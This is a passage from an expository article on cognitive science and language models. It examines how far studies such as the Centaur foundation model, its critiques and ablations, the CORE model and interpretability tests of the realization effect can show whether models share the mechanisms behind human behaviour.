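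In an invented example, M would produce E on the famous version of an experiment with a probability of 0.8, and recall would produce it with a probability of 0.7. Seeing E multiplies the odds of M over recall by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, M's probability rises from 50% to only about 53%.

The researchers then write a version that has new content and doesn't name the experiment. E still has a probability of 0.8 under M, but now only 0.1 under recall. Seeing E multiplies the odds of M by eight and raises its probability from 50% to 89%. If E doesn't appear, M's probability falls from 50% to 18%, whereas on the famous version it would have fallen only to 40%.

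The eightfold gain assumes that the new content doesn't interfere with M and that there is no other explanation for E. If M would produce E only 40% of the time on the unfamiliar material, the odds rise fourfold instead. Now suppose a simple shortcut, such as copying the majority's answer, would also produce E 80% of the time on the new version. If M, recall and the shortcut were equally likely to begin with, M's probability rises from 33% to only 47%. The test has nearly ruled out recall but can't separate M from the shortcut. The unnamed prompts with invented content in PsyAgentBench have the same limit. Ten more rewordings wouldn't help, because the shortcut would pass all of them.

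To distinguish M from a shortcut, researchers need a change to the task that affects only one of them. Several such changes can be much more informative than a single match with human behaviour, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of mistakes. For example, adding "not" to the rule in the card task helps separate confirmation bias from matching bias. GPT-5's mistakes about the chef became rare when the sentence made clear that someone had hired him, which is what we would expect if the ambiguity caused them.

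### Centaur

The dispute over Centaur is about how far this kind of inference can go. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and turned each person's session into a written transcript. A transcript contains the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines and won or lost points.

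The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' choices. They kept its original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, 0.15% as many as the original. They scored the model only on the choices, so that it wouldn't also be trained to write instructions.

Centaur was scored on the probability, p, that it gave to each choice a person actually made. The score is the average of −ln p, so lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. On people whose data it hadn't trained on, Centaur scored 0.44, the same as if it had given every actual choice a probability of 64%. The equivalent probability is 56% for the original Llama and 57% for the models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

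The researchers also tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data. The rows of this table can't be compared with each other because the tasks had different numbers of options.

| | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar experiments, new people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
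| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

These tasks are new to different degrees. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur's training had included choices between two options and among more than three, so choosing among exactly three was not a large step. Logical reasoning was a bigger change, because the researchers had deliberately kept it out of the training data. In the later study of post-training, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur also predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did on other new tasks, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

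Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, said in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, an article in The New York Times, that Centaur was the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". Critics accept much of its predictive success but dispute that description. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that its creators never gave it severe tests, which a wrong model would probably fail, and that nothing in it corresponds to the basic limits of the human mind. O'Grady (2025) reports that critics found Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times.

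Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers run the model. When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, the transcript contains that person's earlier choices. When it simulates a whole session, it continues from its own choices, so an early departure from human behaviour can affect everything that follows. Binz and colleagues found human-like results in simulations of three tasks. On one of them, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. But when Namazova and colleagues simulated a task in which the better option changes partway through, Centaur sometimes never adjusted. They conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough to make a model a good simulated participant.

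### Taking away the instructions

If Centaur predicts choices by working out what a task requires, its predictions should get worse when researchers remove the task description. Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could beat specialised models without the description, using only the participant's earlier choices. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can make decent predictions from these habits alone.

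Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried three changes on the four tasks where Centaur had its largest advantage. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. With only the choices left, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. With no instructions, or with the order to answer "J", it beat them on all four. Centaur did significantly worse after every change, so it had been using some of the missing information. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

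The false-instruction test is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript still showed that participant pressing other keys. A person asked to predict the next choice would reasonably conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction. The test does show that Centaur can't be relied on to follow a new instruction that contradicts the rest of a transcript, which matters to anyone who wants to use it to try out new experiments.

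Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on smaller models that they had trained on the same data. They removed information in stages across 27 experiments and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − original score).

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing evenly among them. With two options, a model whose score worsens from 0.44 to 0.48 has an R of 0.213/0.253 = 0.84, so it has kept 84% of its advantage. These are the averages for eight models:

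| What the transcript contained | R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of details | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −0.26 |

A negative R means that the model did worse than guessing. Removing the instructions made little difference, probably because the rest of a transcript usually reveals the task. For example, a reader can work out the aim of a gardening game from lines about which trees earned points. Removing the details of what participants saw and won erased all the models' gains, so they couldn't have been relying only on habits in people's choices. Xie and Zhu's result held on the two tasks in this set that they had also studied, but not on average across the set.

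These tests didn't use Centaur itself, and the models had never trained on transcripts full of vague phrases. Unfamiliar text may therefore explain some of the loss, and a model trained only on earlier choices might do better than −0.26.

Oh and Gobet avoided this problem in another test by shuffling the order of earlier trials without changing their wording. In one task, people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, so the order of trials shouldn't matter, and shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In another, each offer depended on the person's last answer, so the order should matter, and shuffling did change the predictions.

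All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's trained models beat the best untrained one on new people in experiments from the training data, but only three did so on 18 new experiments.

### Does predicting people explain them?

Even a model that uses the right information may not explain how people use it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur moves research away from a theory of the mind because it specifies no mental mechanisms. A theory has to rule out some results, and any serious theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones, or old events better than recent ones. But a network like Centaur could probably learn to predict such results if researchers trained it on them. Its success with real data therefore does little to explain why human memory works as it does.

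Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the spaceship task, without training them on people's choices, and some came close to Centaur's accuracy. They argue that if quite different systems can predict the same choices about equally well, accurate prediction can't identify the process behind those choices. They make the same argument about brain scans. Centaur's creators had found that its internal activity predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, but models that weren't trained on people's choices could also reach high levels of agreement with brain activity.

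In the *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues say that the next step is to translate Centaur into a finished theory, and they give an example of how this might work. In an experiment by other researchers, people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. The earlier analysis suggested that people weighted each rating by the expert's reliability. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to describe what people were doing, and it proposed a simpler rule: people chose the product with more positive ratings, and used the most reliable expert's rating to break a tie.

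This rule fitted the data better than the earlier one, with an AIC of 181.7 (a measure of poor fit that also penalises complexity), but Centaur fitted better still, at 72.5. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers combined the two parts of the rule in a weighted average, instead of using the second only for ties, the AIC fell to 71.7. The new rule is as accurate as Centaur and can be stated in one sentence. It also changes the second premise of the original argument, because people may not have been using the process that psychologists attributed to them.

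Oh and Gobet recommend using models like Centaur to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so where an existing theory could improve. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from the choices of participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested these theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that theories developed from simulated data can generalise to humans.

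Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's creators, have since built CORE, a model that does propose mechanisms (*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, 2026). They call Centaur a black box and say that fitting people's choices is necessary but not sufficient for a model of cognition. CORE stores associations in several layers of memory. At each step it predicts its next input from memory and stores only the error in that prediction, while older associations fade. Centaur has about a hundred thousand times as many parameters as CORE, but CORE predicted people's choices better in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison may favour CORE because it had trained on other sessions from all 62 studies, while some of those studies were probably new to Centaur.

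CORE also reproduced 50 of 67 effects when the researchers simulated the original experiments. It reproduced 42 without forgetting and 22 with only one layer of memory. It often failed where people use knowledge from outside the laboratory, such as when they spot ungrammatical sentences. Each part of CORE has a specific function, so researchers can remove one and see which effects disappear. This answers some of the critics' complaints, but it shows only which parts CORE needs, and people could produce the same effects with different ones.

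### Evidence from inside a model

Researchers can also look for M in the model's internal activity. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) did this for the realization effect. People tend to take more risk after losing money on an investment they still hold (a paper loss), perhaps because they could still win the money back. Once they have sold the investment and the loss is final (a realised loss), they tend to take less. The usual explanation is that people keep something like a mental account for each investment, and selling closes it.

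The researchers first gave 25 models written scenarios and asked how much they would bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Larger paper losses raised the bets, as they do in people. Larger realised losses also raised the bets, whereas in people they lower them. The models responded to the descriptions but did not reproduce the human effect, so the third premise of the argument already failed in this experiment.

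Walsh and Barkett then tested whether a small model, Gemma 3 4B, at least represented the difference between the two kinds of loss. They recorded its internal activity on 756 pairs of scenarios that differed in whether the outcome was final. They subtracted the average activity for open outcomes from the average for final ones to get a direction, a pattern of activity that should be stronger when an outcome is final. The pattern was stronger for the final outcome in 91% of new pairs from the same source and in 81% of the pairs that asked about bets or investments.

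To test whether the model used this information, the researchers added the pattern to its activity while it was choosing a bet. If the pattern made the model bet less after realised losses, strengthening it should lower the bets and reversing it should raise them. The median bet didn't change in either case. The average rose by about 15 francs at one setting that strengthened the pattern and by about 12 when the pattern was reversed. Information that researchers can read from a model's activity may therefore have no clear effect on its choices.

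The result doesn't show that the representation has no effect. In a rougher check, the researchers asked Gemma to label each outcome as realised or paper, and adding the pattern raised the share labelled realised from 14% to only 20%. An intervention that barely changed the model's answer to a direct question may have been too weak, or in the wrong place, to change its bets. Walsh and Barkett doubt that it was too weak, because even a weak effect should have reversed when they reversed the pattern. But noise could hide a small effect, and about a quarter of the answers were unusable. They also tested only one layer of one small model. Since the models as a group didn't show the human effect, there was little human-like behaviour for the representation to explain.

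Interventions are more convincing when the model already shows the behaviour. Ding's models did carry over the misreading of the deer sentence, and replacing their representation of "the deer" removed most of the effect, although this identifies only one part of the process.

A model's written reasoning contains useful information. Studdiford and Lupyan found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning helped to predict how accurately people would answer the same questions. But the text can reflect how hard a question is without causing the answer. Qwen3-8B, for example, reasoned its way to "Indifferent" and then chose $30. Researchers can test the connection by deleting or changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. Oh and Gobet describe one study of risky choices in which a model's written reasoning did affect how well the model predicted people's choices, so the text can matter. A person's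 explanation of a choice needs similar checks, because people also defend answers they reached in some other way.

### Are tests made for people valid for models?

Psychologists study minds they can't observe directly, so their methods suit models whose internal workings companies keep secret. A researcher can change one detail of a scenario, hold the rest constant and compare the answers. Ullman found this way that GPT-3.5 ignored the bag's transparency, and researchers used the same method to separate the effect of a familiar name from that of unfamiliar content. These comparisons can rule out a proposed process even when they can't establish which process the model uses.

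The same test may measure different abilities in people and language models. A person who repeats back a long string of digits must have held them in memory, so the length of the string measures short-term memory capacity. A language model can look back at the digits in its prompt, so its score may measure how reliably it copies text. This would explain why Centaur recalled more digits than people can. A low score could be just as misleading if the model had the ability but misread the answer format.

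Even if a test works for people, researchers therefore need new evidence before they can interpret a model's score in the same way. The score should change when they make the supposed ability harder to use, stay much the same when they change irrelevant details, and agree with other tests of the same ability. If a model repeats long strings of digits as accurately as short ones, for example, it makes little sense to call its score a measure of short-term memory.

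Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur's creators also skipped a simpler check, which was to give people the written version of the go/no-go task. In this task, people press a key when they see one signal and hold back when they see another. The original version tests whether they can stop themselves in time, but a written transcript puts no time pressure on the reader. The human data came from 463 people who did the original version. If people made very different mistakes on the written version, that would show that the translation had changed the task, and the original results would be the wrong ones to compare with the model's.
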